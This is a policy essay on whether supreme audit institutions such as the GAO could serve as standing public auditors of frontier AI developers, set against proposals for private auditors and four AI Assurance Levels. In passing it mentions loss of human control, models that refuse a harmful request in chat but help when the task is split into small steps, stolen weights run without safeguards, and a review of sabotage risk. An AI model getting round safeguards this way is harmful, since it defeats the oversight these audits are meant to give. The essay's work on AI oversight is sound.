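# Supreme audit institutions as a model for a standing government auditor of frontier AI developers

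## What a supreme audit institution is and what it is entitled to see

A supreme audit institution (SAI) is a country's highest public audit body. It examines the government's accounts and work from outside, with legal rights to see records and legal protection against interference. Nearly every country has one. Examples include the UK National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Most SAIs belong to the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), which writes standards for the profession. INTOSAI's statutes (2022) define an SAI as a public body, whatever its name or structure, that independently exercises a state's highest public auditing function under a law or another formal act of the state. Some SAIs are courts, some are boards, and others are offices headed by a single official.

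Whether a body like a supreme audit institution (SAI) could serve as a permanent public auditor of the companies that build the most capable AI systems depends first on what SAIs do in an audit, which records they can demand, and what gives them the right to do so.

### How an audit runs

An SAI normally chooses what it audits. Section 13 of *The Lima Declaration* (1977), INTOSAI's founding statement of principles, provides for SAIs to set their own audit programmes, although some public bodies keep a right to request a particular audit. Suppose an SAI chooses a hospital-building programme. Under INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the auditor first agrees the terms with the health ministry, including the audit's scope and access to data. The auditor then studies how the ministry runs the programme and where error, waste or fraud is most likely.

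The auditor also needs audit criteria, the standards against which it judges the evidence. Criteria can come from laws, regulations, professional standards or accepted good practice, and the report's readers should be able to see them. Under INTOSAI's definition of public-sector auditing, the auditor gathers and weighs evidence to determine whether conditions, or someone's account of them, conform to established criteria.

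Much of the work is gathering evidence. Auditors inspect files, watch staff at work, question officials, ask outsiders for confirmation, redo calculations and repeat procedures to see whether they get the same result. They can rarely look at everything, so section 13 of the Lima Declaration calls for samples large enough to support a judgement on the whole. Where the SAI lacks a skill, it may bring in outside experts, but it keeps sole responsibility for the report.

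The ministry can respond to the findings before the report is published, but the auditor decides what goes into it. The auditor discusses the preliminary findings with the ministry to confirm they are valid, and section 17 requires the auditor to give due consideration to the ministry's point of view. Section 11 obliges the ministry to comment on the findings within a fixed period and to state what it has done about them. After publication, the auditor checks whether the ministry has dealt with the problems and may write a further report if it has not.

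Under INTOSAI's standards, an auditor disclaims an opinion, in effect publicly refusing to give one, if it cannot obtain enough evidence and the gap is both pervasive and material (likely to influence the decisions of the report's readers). Even a favourable opinion offers at best reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. The weaker form, limited assurance, means only that the auditor made a smaller set of checks and found nothing to suggest a breach of the criteria.

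### Financial, legality and performance audit

The same hospital programme could go through three kinds of audit. In a financial audit, the auditor checks whether the ministry's financial statements are free of material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. In a legality audit, which INTOSAI's current standards call a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the ministry kept to the laws, budget resolutions, codes and agreed terms that govern it. In a performance audit, the auditor checks whether the programme was economical, efficient and effective. The auditor might ask, for example, whether the ministry overpaid for the hospitals or built them where few patients live.

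SAIs traditionally audited legality and the regularity of accounts. Section 4 of the Lima Declaration gave performance audit equal importance and extended it to the full range of government activity, including how the administration organises itself.

In a financial audit, the ministry makes a statement about itself and the auditor tests it. INTOSAI calls this an attestation engagement. In a performance audit there is usually no such statement, so the auditor measures the subject directly. An auditor of AI developers could use either approach, testing the statements that developers publish about the safety of their models or measuring something they have not reported on.

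### An auditor general, a court or a board

Accounts of the field usually sort SAIs into three forms. Gilles Miller, a senior auditor at the French audit court, calls them the Westminster, judicial and board models in *Overview of the different models of SAIs and focus on the jurisdictional model*, and traces their modern shape to the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

The Westminster model originated in the United Kingdom. An independent office attached to Parliament audits the government's accounts and evaluates public policy on the legislature's behalf. In the UK this is the National Audit Office, headed by a single official, the Comptroller and Auditor General. Britain's then Department for International Development (DFID, 2004) noted that most Commonwealth countries use the same system, and Miller places the United States in the same family. The auditor in this model cannot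 punish anyone. Its reports take effect through the legislators, officials and journalists who read them.

France has an audit court, the Cour des comptes, which both audits and judges. According to Miller, about fifty countries have an SAI of this type. These courts can hold individual managers of public money liable. Depending on the country, they can impose fines, order compensation for the loss, or do either. A conviction under French law requires either a serious offence with significant financial damage or proof that the official had a personal interest in the offence. In most countries these courts have no jurisdiction over government ministers. The number of rulings ranges from dozens in most countries to several thousand in Brazil. South Africa, Thailand and Latvia, which come from the other tradition, have recently given their SAIs powers to penalise the misuse of public money.

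Japan's supreme audit institution, the Board of Audit, is a collegiate body. *The Board of Audit Act* (1947, English text from Japanese Law Translation) makes it independent of the Cabinet and puts three commissioners at its head. The Cabinet appoints them with the consent of both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, for five-year terms, renewable once. A commissioner loses office only on narrow grounds, such as a prison sentence, or a finding of incapacity or breach of duty by the other commissioners that both houses endorse. According to Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2019), the three decide by consensus, so no single appointee controls what the Board finds.

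These categories overlap. Miller describes the board model as one without judicial powers, yet Japan's Board rules on whether an official who has lost public cash must repay it. This fits the OECD's view that the parliamentary and judicial forms are the two main models and the board is derived from them. A new auditor could also mix features, for instance by combining a board's collective decisions with a parliamentary auditor's lack of punitive power.

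### The Lima Declaration, section by section

Delegates to INTOSAI's ninth congress adopted the Lima Declaration by acclamation in October 1977. Several of its sections are relevant to whether the model would suit an AI company.

Section 2 distinguishes pre-audit, a review before the administration acts, from post-audit, a review afterwards. Every SAI must carry out post-audit. INTOSAI left pre-audit to each country's law because it can prevent damage but creates an excessive amount of work and blurs responsibility. For example, an official whose payment the auditor approved in advance can point to that approval if the payment turns out to be improper. The case for pre-audit may be stronger with AI, because an audit that starts only after a dangerous model's release may come too late to do much good. But an auditor that had cleared a model in advance would still share the blame for what followed,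 and would later have to audit its own decision.

Section 3 concerns internal audit, in which staff who answer to an organisation's head check its work. The SAI, as external auditor, examines how effective those internal auditors are. If they are effective, the two divide the work between them, but the SAI keeps its right to audit everything. AI developers have in-house teams that test models and review risks. A public auditor on this pattern would first assess how far it could trust those teams, and would repeat their work where it could not.

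Sections 5 to 7 deal with independence. Under section 5, an SAI must be independent of the body it audits and protected against outside influence. The constitution must provide for its existence, and a supreme court must protect it against interference. INTOSAI conceded in the same section that a state institution cannot be absolutely independent of the state. Section 6 extends the protection to the SAI's decision-makers, mainly through constitutional rules on their removal, and requires that audit staff not depend on audited organisations for their careers. Under section 7, an SAI may apply for funds directly to the body that decides the national budget and may spend its allotment as it sees fit, which makes it harder for a minister to respond to a critical report by cutting its budget.

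Under Section 10 of the Lima Declaration, an SAI has access to all records and documents relating to financial management, and may request, orally or in writing, any information it considers necessary. The SAI chooses whether to work at the audited body's premises or its own, and either the law or the SAI sets the deadline for handing over documents. If a country has written these powers into law, the auditor has statutory access, meaning a right to see records, systems or staff without needing the audited party's consent. An auditor working under a contract has only the access the contract allows, and may lose it when the contract ends.

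Section 16 requires the SAI to report every year to parliament or another responsible public body, and requires that the report be published. The SAI may also report important findings during the year. The annual report generally covers all of the SAI's activities, but where the law protects an interest, the SAI weighs that interest against the benefits of disclosure.

Section 23, which covers companies under private law in which the state takes part, comes closest to the situation of an AI developer. The SAI audits such a company if the government has a substantial holding, particularly a majority, or exercises a dominating influence over it. These audits should take place after the fact and address economy, efficiency and effectiveness. Reports to parliament and the public must respect industrial and trade secrets. This restricts what the auditor publishes, but nothing in the section entitles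 the company to keep a secret from the auditor. AI developers would have strong commercial reasons, and sometimes security reasons, to object to publication of their methods. Under a principle public auditors have had for almost fifty years, the auditor deals with the commercial objection by reading the material and leaving the secret out of the report.

Under Section 24, the SAI may audit how recipients use subsidies. If the subsidy is particularly high, either in itself or relative to the recipient's revenue and capital, the audit can extend to the recipient's entire financial management. A recipient that misuses the subsidy must repay it.

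### The eight principles of the Mexico Declaration

Thirty years later INTOSAI's members restated the conditions for independence in the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007). It has eight principles:

1. an effective legal framework that spells out the SAI's independence, and its application in practice;
2. independence for the SAI's head and members, with security in office and protection from prosecution for doing their jobs;
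3. a mandate broad enough for the work, and freedom to decide how to carry it out;
4. unrestricted access to information;
5. a right, and also a duty, to report what it finds;
6. freedom to decide the content and timing of reports, and to publish them;
7. effective mechanisms for following up recommendations;
8. financial and administrative autonomy, with adequate staff and money.

Each principle has more detailed provisions under it, which INTOSAI regarded as the ideal. Its members acknowledged in the preamble that no SAI at the time met all of them. The text is therefore better read as a set of aims for audit bodies than as a description of them. The INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), which supports SAIs in developing countries, stresses in *What is SAI Independence* that an SAI needs independence both in law and in practice. Independence in practice is under strain, and OECD/IDI's *Strengthening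 the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) cites a global survey that recorded a decline for the third cycle in a row.

The third principle also bars SAIs from auditing government policy itself, unless a law specifically requires it. They audit only how officials carry out the policy, and they may not take part in managing the organisations they audit.

### Principles without a treaty

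Neither declaration is a treaty. INTOSAI's full members are audit bodies, mostly national ones, rather than states. It began in 1953 with 34 audit bodies at a congress in Cuba and now has 195 full members, according to Du's *Dedication to XXV INCOSAI*, published in its journal. The Supreme Audit Office of the Slovak Republic, in *INTOSAI*, classes it as a non-governmental organisation with special consultative status at the UN Economic and Social Council. It is based in Vienna, and the president of Austria's audit court is its secretary general. A congress of the members, held every three years, can adopt standards for auditors but cannot oblige a government to give auditors access to its files.

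The UN General Assembly cautiously endorsed the Lima and Mexico principles in resolution 66/209, *Promoting the efficiency, accountability, effectiveness and transparency of public administration* (2011), which it adopted without a vote. The resolution encouraged member states to apply the principles "in a manner consistent with their national institutional structures". Two months earlier, twenty states, including Germany, Mexico, Russia and South Africa, had sponsored a firmer draft, *Promoting the efficiency, transparency and accountability of public administration* (2011), which called upon states to apply the principles and had no clause about national structures.

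The General Assembly repeated the milder wording in resolution 69/228, *Promoting and fostering the efficiency, accountability, effectiveness and transparency of public administration* (2014), and again in resolution 79/231, under the same title (UN General Assembly, 2024). Such encouragement creates no legal duty. An SAI's power to demand a document comes from its own country's constitution and statutes. INTOSAI has no power of inspection, so an international auditor of AI developers could not derive one from it.

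### Access follows public money

An SAI can have formidable powers in its own country, but they attach to public funds. Section 1 of the Lima Declaration derives the idea of audit from the principle that managing public money is a trust. The third Mexico principle allows an SAI to follow public money, resources or assets to any recipient, "regardless of its legal nature". A private company is therefore not exempt as such, but the SAI's power to audit it depends on its having received public money, resources or assets. The fourth principle provides for unrestricted access, but only to the information an SAI needs for its statutory responsibilities. Even when section 22 of the Lima Declaration called for audits of electronic data processing in 1977, the reason it gave was the considerable sums spent on the equipment.

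Japan's Board of Audit Act requires the Board to audit any corporation in which the state has put up half or more of the capital. The Board may also audit bodies that have received a subsidy or a state loan, that have some state capital, or that borrow under a state guarantee. It may audit suppliers and contractors too, but only the accounts that relate to their contract with the state. A body under audit must admit the Board's inspectors and hand over the books they request. In the Japanese Law Translation text, Article 28 also lets the Board ask any other party for materials or expert opinions, but unlike the article on bodies under audit, it contains no duty to comply.

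Most frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, fall outside such a list for nearly everything they do. Private investors own them, and investors and customers pay for the training. When a government buys access to a model, its auditor can examine the price and whether the service worked, but the purchase doesn't entitle the auditor to read the training logs of the supplier's next model or check the supplier's claims about that model's dangers. GAO's head, the Comptroller General, can subpoena records from private parties, but only where a law or an agreement already gives GAO a right to them.

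Section 23 of the Lima Declaration could apply to a developer with a large state shareholding, and section 24 to one with a heavy subsidy. Section 24 gives access to financial management, so an auditor who wanted to see safety tests would have to argue that they are part of it. The argument would be easier under section 23, because a performance audit of a state-controlled AI company could hardly ignore whether its models were safe to sell.

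SAIs have not asked for a wider mandate over private developers. At their October 2025 congress in Egypt, they made AI one of two technical themes. The *Sharm El-Sheikh Declaration* (2025) endorses the responsible use of AI in SAIs' own audits and the importance of auditing governments' use of it, but does not mention private developers. The other theme points to an indirect route. INTOSAI's members stressed their role in auditing central banks and financial regulators, and an SAI can likewise audit a public agency that deals with AI companies. GAO could examine how well CAISSI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests AI models (called CAISI until autumn 2026), does its job. Such an audit would reach the material that developers had given to CAISSI, but not the developers' own files.

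### What there would be to audit

Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are distinguished by their training runs, the computing processes that produce models from data. Many other companies build products on models they did not train, and a regime for frontier developers would not cover most of those companies. During a training run, the developer's software feeds text and other material through the model and gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, so that its outputs come closer to what the developer is training for. A large run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. It leaves behind logs, code, configuration files and a record of hardware use, which an AI auditor would use roughly as a financial auditor uses ledgers and invoices.

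A safety claim is a developer's statement about the risks of a model, or about the tests and safeguards applied to it. For example, a developer might say that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Three kinds of outsider could take an interest in that claim, and each would do different work.

An evaluator tests the model to measure what it can do or tends to do. For the weapons claim, the evaluator might ask the model several hundred questions and have biologists grade the answers. Black-box access shows the evaluator only inputs and outputs, while white-box access also shows the model's internal workings.

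An auditor would treat that measurement as one piece of evidence. The auditor would want to know whether the developer had tested the version it later released, whether it had left out unfavourable results, and whether the results supported the wording of the claim. The auditor would also need criteria, from a law, a technical standard or the developer's own published policy. The auditor would then report a conclusion to the audit's intended users, perhaps a legislature or the public.

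A supervisor oversees a company continuously and can order changes as well as report, just as a banking authority can restrict what a bank does. If the evidence for the same weapons claim were poor, a supervisor could tell the developer to hold back the model until it had repaired the safeguards. A parliamentary-style auditor could only publish the finding and check later what the developer had done about it.

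## The case for a standing public auditor of AI developers

Frontier developers usually choose the tests behind their published safety claims and decide what counts as a pass. A commentary in Fortune (2026) contrasts this with aviation and finance, where Boeing does not decide alone whether a plane is ready to fly and listed companies do not give themselves a clean audit. The comparison supports outside checks but does not establish who should make them. The leading US proposals would assign them to private verifiers, and according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, developers would typically select and pay those verifiers.

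An auditor on the SAI pattern would be a permanent public office created by statute. It would report to the legislature, choose what to audit, issue no licences, and have no stake in any product. Proposals for public AI auditing are usually for a regulator or a testing institute, so the case for this kind of office has to draw on those proposals, the principles of public audit, and a 1975 American law on government audits of private oil companies.

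### What such an office would add

A developer that commissions an audit also decides what the audit covers. It could pay for a review of its cybersecurity and leave out its claims about biological weapons. A public auditor that set its own programme could examine whichever claim looked weakest. Since the developer couldn't predict the choice, it would have a reason to keep good evidence for all its claims, even those the auditor never examined. GAO once chose most of its work itself. *GAO's Role in Energy Policy* (Peach, 1978), written by a deputy director of its energy division, puts the self-initiated share at about 65 per cent, with the rest requested by Congress.

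The lack of a licensing power is also an advantage. An auditor that doesn't approve models can report a fault in one, or in the regulator that approved it, without admitting its own error. Under Section 9 of INTOSAI's Lima Declaration, a government remains fully responsible for its acts whatever its auditor finds, unless the findings have the force of a judgment. A statute could apply the same rule to AI companies, so that a favourable report would not shield a developer from responsibility.

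Developers also replace their models often, and a permanent auditor could compare each new model with the last. It would notice if a developer had dropped a test that the previous model nearly failed, or had quietly raised its threshold for concern. A consultant hired for a single release would probably miss both.

Finally, the auditor's reports to the legislature would give lawmakers facts that neither a company nor a ministry had selected. Congress wanted the same kind of information about the oil industry in the 1970s.

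### The oil-company precedent

In 1975, US energy policy relied on industry figures that much of the public doubted. That year, Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which let the Comptroller General check the figures against the companies' own books. The power, now in the US Code section *Verification examinations* (2021), does not depend on public money. It covers any company that must report energy information to certain federal bodies. It also covers energy businesses above the retail level that have given a federal agency information it uses, even voluntarily. For large integrated oil companies, it extends to financial information about their energy business, whether or not an agency has ever received it. Congressional committees responsible for energy can require the Comptroller General to conduct an examination.

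The US Code section *Powers and duties of Comptroller General* (2021) also gives GAO strong investigative powers. GAO can subpoena witnesses and documents, demand written answers under oath, enter business premises, copy records and take samples of fuel stocks. Peach mentioned civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If releasing geological data would put its owner at a significant competitive disadvantage, GAO may disclose it only to a committee of Congress.

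GAO used the law soon after it passed. Comptroller General Staats (1978) reported in *GAO Work Involving Title V of the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* that by the end of July 1978 GAO had requested information from 74 energy companies and audited records on site at 37. None had refused outright, and GAO had not needed a subpoena. In one audit, it found more than $26 million of overcharges and questionable charges for shipping imported crude oil. Exxon, Getty and Mobil disputed parts of the report, and GAO changed some statements, but the total stayed about the same. In another audit, GAO traced the foreign oil purchases of the five largest US oil companies to individual transactions and concluded that the companies' reports to the government were generally accurate.

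A third audit, of coal under federal leases, is closest to what an AI auditor would have to do. The 20 largest leaseholders estimated their recoverable coal at 10.5 billion tons, while the US Geological Survey estimated 12.8 billion for the same leases. GAO examined the methods behind both estimates and, with help from a consultant geologist, recalculated the reserves for four leases. It found more coal than either the companies or the Survey had estimated, because both had left out some seams, and concluded that neither set of estimates was reliable.

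By GAO's own account of its first years with the power, some companies delayed, and the company that built the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline routed requests through a law firm, which left GAO with "much uncertainty about the completeness and accuracy" of what it received. Still, the episode shows that a legislature's auditor can have a role in examining a private company's files. The power remains in the US Code, although in 1996 Congress removed the duty to report on it annually.

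### Three ways to create an AI auditor

Legislators could widen the mandate of an existing SAI to cover private developers. In the United States, Congress could reuse much of the wording of the 1975 law, replacing energy information with safety information. If a developer then told a federal agency that its model gave no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon, GAO could compare that statement with the test logs. The law would have to define which developers it covered and which records they had to keep. It would need to let GAO run tests on the model itself, as the 1975 law lets it sample fuel stocks. It would also have to cover more than statements made to agencies, or a developer could avoid an audit by telling the government nothing. Congress could model this broader coverage on the provision for integrated oil companies.

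The auditor would also need criteria to audit against. For oil and gas producers, the 1975 Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, to see that they followed set accounting practices. An AI law would need a similar requirement for safety tests.

Congress has expanded GAO's work before. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gives two examples: in 1974 GAO began policing cases in which a president withholds money that Congress has voted, and in 1996 it gained a role in reviewing regulations. Section 18 of the Lima Declaration calls for an SAI's basic powers to be set out in the constitution. In countries where the constitution ties those powers to public money, extending them to AI developers could be harder, because an ordinary statute may not be enough.

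A legislature could instead create a separate office on the same pattern. The statute would have to provide everything an SAI already has, including rules on the head's appointment and dismissal, a protected budget, rights of access and a duty to publish. The office could have its own pay scale and secure facilities from the start, and a mistake on an AI audit would not damage the national auditor's standing in other fields. The main drawback is that the office would have only a handful of companies to audit. Those companies would be the obvious next employers of its staff, and a government that disliked its reports would find the office easier to abolish than a body like GAO.

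The most modest option is for the SAI to audit only the public bodies that oversee AI. In the United States this needs no new law. GAO may evaluate any programme the government carries out under existing law if a house of Congress orders it, a committee with jurisdiction requests it, or the Comptroller General decides to (GAO 2004). In related work, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 AI-related requirements with government-wide effect in federal laws, orders and guidance. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) would give GAO and the agencies' inspectors general a larger role, as outside auditors of the AI systems that agencies use, partly because an agency's own auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review.

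But such audits cover only the overseeing agency's own files, so if developers had withheld test results from the agency, GAO could only report that they were missing. Even the agency's files may be hard to get. In the 1970s GAO complained that the Federal Energy Administration, then the energy regulator, was reluctant to give it full access to information on refinery audits, although the law entitled GAO to data in the regulator's possession "from any public or private source whatever".

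For the United States, the first option looks strongest because it combines an established institution with a tested form of access. The third could start immediately, and Congress might learn from its reports how much government overseers are missing.

### What nine other industries suggest

This leaves open how much of the checking a public body should do itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine existing audit regimes to address that question. Eight are American and cover the airworthiness of civil aircraft, medical software, radio-frequency devices, public companies' annual reports, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is European and covers large online platforms.

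They rated each industry high, medium or low on seven factors. Most of these are hard to measure directly, so they used stand-ins.

| Factor | Stand-in |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length of international technical standards, and the share still in development |
| Possible harm to third parties | Likelihood and impact of a related event in the UK's National Risk Register |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the audit procedure is |
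| Sensitivity of the information | Government restrictions on who may see it |
| Market concentration | The Herfindahl index, which rises as fewer firms hold more of the market |
| Specialised skill | Salaries for comparable private jobs |
| Public concern | Number of Google News results |

The first four together make up what they call criticality. They then recorded who developed the audit method in each industry, who collected the evidence and who judged it. Public bodies did more of this work where criticality and market concentration were high, and took part in all three stages in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private firms did most of the work on annual reports and radio devices, where the possible harm is smaller and there are too many companies or products for a public body to examine each one.

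Stein and colleagues derived a three-step decision procedure from this pattern. First, the policymaker asks how critical an audit is. If it is highly critical, the auditor should be a public body or a specialist appointed by one. The company may choose its auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. Second, the policymaker asks who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skill and access. A large volume of audits favours private firms, provided the work doesn't require sensitive information. Third, the policymaker matches the auditor to those needs.

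Under the procedure, public bodies should be directly involved in AI model tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information and need white-box access or something close to it. Private auditors under public oversight could review a developer's governance and security and run standard black-box tests.

This supports the case for a public auditor, but an SAI is an awkward fit for the role. SAIs have the most experience in examining records and management, which is roughly the work that Stein and colleagues would leave to private firms. They reserve the most technical work for the state, and had in mind regulators and AI safety institutes, the government centres that test models. An SAI could partly make up for its lack of technical experience by appointing specialists to run the tests and judging the results itself.

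The comparison also supports making the auditor permanent. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in several of the industries learned from continued access to information and could then write more standardised guidelines, which eventually let private auditors take over some of the work. Private parties with inside access may keep what they learn to themselves, as oil companies did with their climate research.

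The study has serious limits, most of which Stein and colleagues state themselves. They described who audits what but did not measure whether any of the regimes worked. They established no causal link, and assumed that a regime tends to be effective if its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. They called the criticality of advanced AI unclear, and they left out what happens after an audit, including enforcement. Small changes could reorder the results, because the study has only nine cases and uses cut-off points that they described as somewhat arbitrary. For instance, they rated public concern about AI risk as high in the main text but medium in the appendix.

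### How many auditors?

Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing if criticality and market concentration stay high. They divided the number of auditing staff at public bodies in other industries by industry revenue, then applied the resulting ratios to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The table uses four of these ratios.

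| Industry | Public auditing staff | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff for a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.92 | 723 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.58 | 340 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | 164 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.19 | 5 |

The range is very wide, and some of the ratios are fragile. The power-grid row scales 11 people up to 340 because the market for grid cybersecurity is small. The appendix gives 66.67 staff per billion dollars for nuclear cybersecurity, but its own inputs, 36 staff and $0.36 billion, give 100.

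The AI industry has also grown well past $25 billion since 2024. At $100 billion, the medical-device ratio would give 654 staff and the aviation ratio 2,892. The need for auditors probably does not grow in proportion to the industry, and Stein and colleagues concede that an industry's size need not match its demand for audits. If a developer doubles its sales of one model, for example, there is still only one model to audit.

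An estimate based on the number of models is more useful. Stein and colleagues asked 11 people with experience of AI auditing, from developers, regulators, universities and non-profits, how much work auditing one model would take. Assuming that AI proved highly critical within one to three years, the respondents estimated that each of four demanding kinds of test would take 10 to 100 full-time staff one month: attacks by expert testers, attempts to draw out hidden abilities or tendencies, studies of how people interact with the model, and studies of its effects on society. Together, the four would take 40 to 400 person-months per model. If developers released 20 major models a year, a public body that ran all four kinds of test on every model would need roughly 70 to 670 people. That agrees with the estimate of hundreds and does not depend on revenue. An SAI would need fewer people, since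 it normally works from samples.

### Staff and pay

It is reasonable to doubt that a public auditor can find such people, since public auditors' traditional skills are in law, economics and accounting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for "technical expertise, capacity, and agility". Farley and Lansang (2025) likewise want governments to require and oversee AI audits, but would have professional auditors carry them out.

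SAIs have had to acquire unfamiliar skills before. Section 14 of the Lima Declaration calls for staff salaries "commensurate with the special requirements of such employment" and allows SAIs to hire outside experts. After the 1975 energy law passed, GAO recruited intensively, opened an office in Houston and built up a staff that included petroleum engineers and geologists. It brought in consultants for narrower questions, such as the labour agreement on the Alaska pipeline.

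GAO has also started work on AI. Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, told members of Congress that its innovation lab included people who had developed AI models in the private sector or elsewhere in government, MeriTalk reported. GAO has published a framework for auditing AI systems, which INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability* describes as a practical blueprint. But the framework covers AI in government programmes, and the lab, which also helps GAO organise its own reports, is far from being able to test a frontier model.

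Hiring enough AI auditors would strain GAO, which had about 3,000 staff in 2018. Adding 300 would increase its workforce by a tenth. Most of them would need technical backgrounds. According to Stein and colleagues, specialists make up more than 70 per cent of the audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices itself.

Pay may be the harder problem. Stein and colleagues consulted salary sites in 2024 and found averages of $150,000 to $182,000 for deep-learning engineers, against $85,000 to $95,000 for financial accountants. Those figures cover the whole job market, and frontier developers compete for the people at the top of it. The Lima principle on salaries doesn't bind any legislature, so a statute would have to exempt these posts from ordinary public pay scales and fund them, and later legislatures would have to keep funding them. GAO itself went through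 steep cuts in budget and staff in the 1990s.

Outside experts would ease the shortage. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited specialists from universities and companies under standing agreements. They also suggest mixed teams that include senior staff of the developer under audit. An SAI could ask these staff to explain how a system works, but the audit would not be independent if they judged the evidence.

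The auditor could also reduce the number of specialists it needed by reviewing more of the existing test evidence and running fewer tests itself. The same experts thought that judging the evidence from a full set of model tests would take 3 to 20 people one month. At 20 models a year, that is 5 to 33 full-time staff, which an existing SAI could plausibly recruit. These staff would rely on tests that the developer or its contractors had run, so they would need enough skill and access to repeat the ones they doubted.

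## The case for private auditors under public rules

Companies listed in the United States hire private firms to audit their accounts, and a public board polices those firms. Many advocates of outside checks on AI developers would copy this arrangement. They argue that private companies and non-profits can attract people able to test a frontier model, grow faster than a government office, and change their methods as the models change. The state would decide who may audit and to what standard, and would punish auditors who do poor work.

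Miles Brundage of AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and 47 co-authors set out this view at length in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The group has a stake in private auditing, since some members work for organisations that already assess developers' models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, or for testing businesses such as UL Solutions. Co-authors did not have to agree with every claim in the paper.

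### Why private auditors

Brundage and colleagues accept that governments can test models well. The British and American AI institutes found safety problems before release, and the developers then dealt with them. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments have the staff or speed to do the bulk of the work.

Their own figures on skill are less one-sided. They estimated that non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute was larger, reporting more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, but the US institute had far fewer people than its UK counterpart.

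The argument about growth is stronger. A private auditor can pay market salaries and expand as soon as a client pays, whereas an SAI has to wait for its budget. Private auditors can also work together. Under the proposal, a lead auditor is responsible for the whole audit and subcontracts parts of it, so an accounting firm might examine a developer's governance while a biosecurity group tests whether the model helps make a pathogen. University researchers could do particular tasks after extra training.

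Private auditing would also keep one institution from holding too much power over AI. Governments will regulate the technology and use it for national security, and Brundage and colleagues would rather not have them audit it as well. This concern applies less to an SAI, which is independent of the ministries. But an SAI is still a single office, and if its methods miss a fault, there may be no other auditor to find it. Several auditors using different methods are less likely to all miss the same fault.

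Finally, customers and insurers also have reasons to want audits. A hospital choosing an AI supplier can't examine every model itself, and an insurer needs some basis for setting a premium. Their demand could support an audit industry without new legislation. But it wouldn't reach every developer, because some don't sell to businesses and others may gain by cutting corners. Brundage and colleagues therefore reject a purely private system and want governments to set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, supervise them, and act against negligent or misleading audits.

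### What they would examine

Auditors under this scheme would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true. They would also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. The proposal covers four groups of risks:

- deliberate misuse, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development;
- behaviour that the developer did not intend, including loss of human control;
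- theft of models or data, and tampering with them;
- harms that arise from people's relationship with AI, such as emotional dependence.

According to Brundage and colleagues, the frontier AI laws of California and New York leave out the last group.

In their view, an audit should cover the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and still mislead readers about the developer. The public chatbot may behave well while staff use an internal model with fewer safeguards. The developer may relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may help carry it out when software breaks the task into many small steps. Strong protections on the public service are also little evidence that the servers holding the model's weights are secure, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

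The auditors would examine the models and their safeguards, the computing hardware, and the company's governance together. Hardware records could reveal an undisclosed training run. Interviews could show whether staff follow the written release procedure.

Each audit conclusion would also state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse if those conditions changed materially. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily.

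### The four AI Assurance Levels

Public auditors already distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Access to the company | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
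| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with some filters switched off | Selected documents, key staff, written statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, which shows some of the internal workings, plus samples of training and test logs | Safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
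| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, plus training data and detailed logs | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As for AAL-3, with tamper-evident logs throughout | Full access for several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests on one system and reads what the developer provides. It can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, and obvious gaps between the developer's policies and its paperwork. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor largely trusts the developer's statements, so it would miss a model it had not been told about or a policy that staff ignore.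 Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the developer's tests, compares release decisions with the written procedure, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. This should expose careless work and selective reporting of good results. The auditor still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

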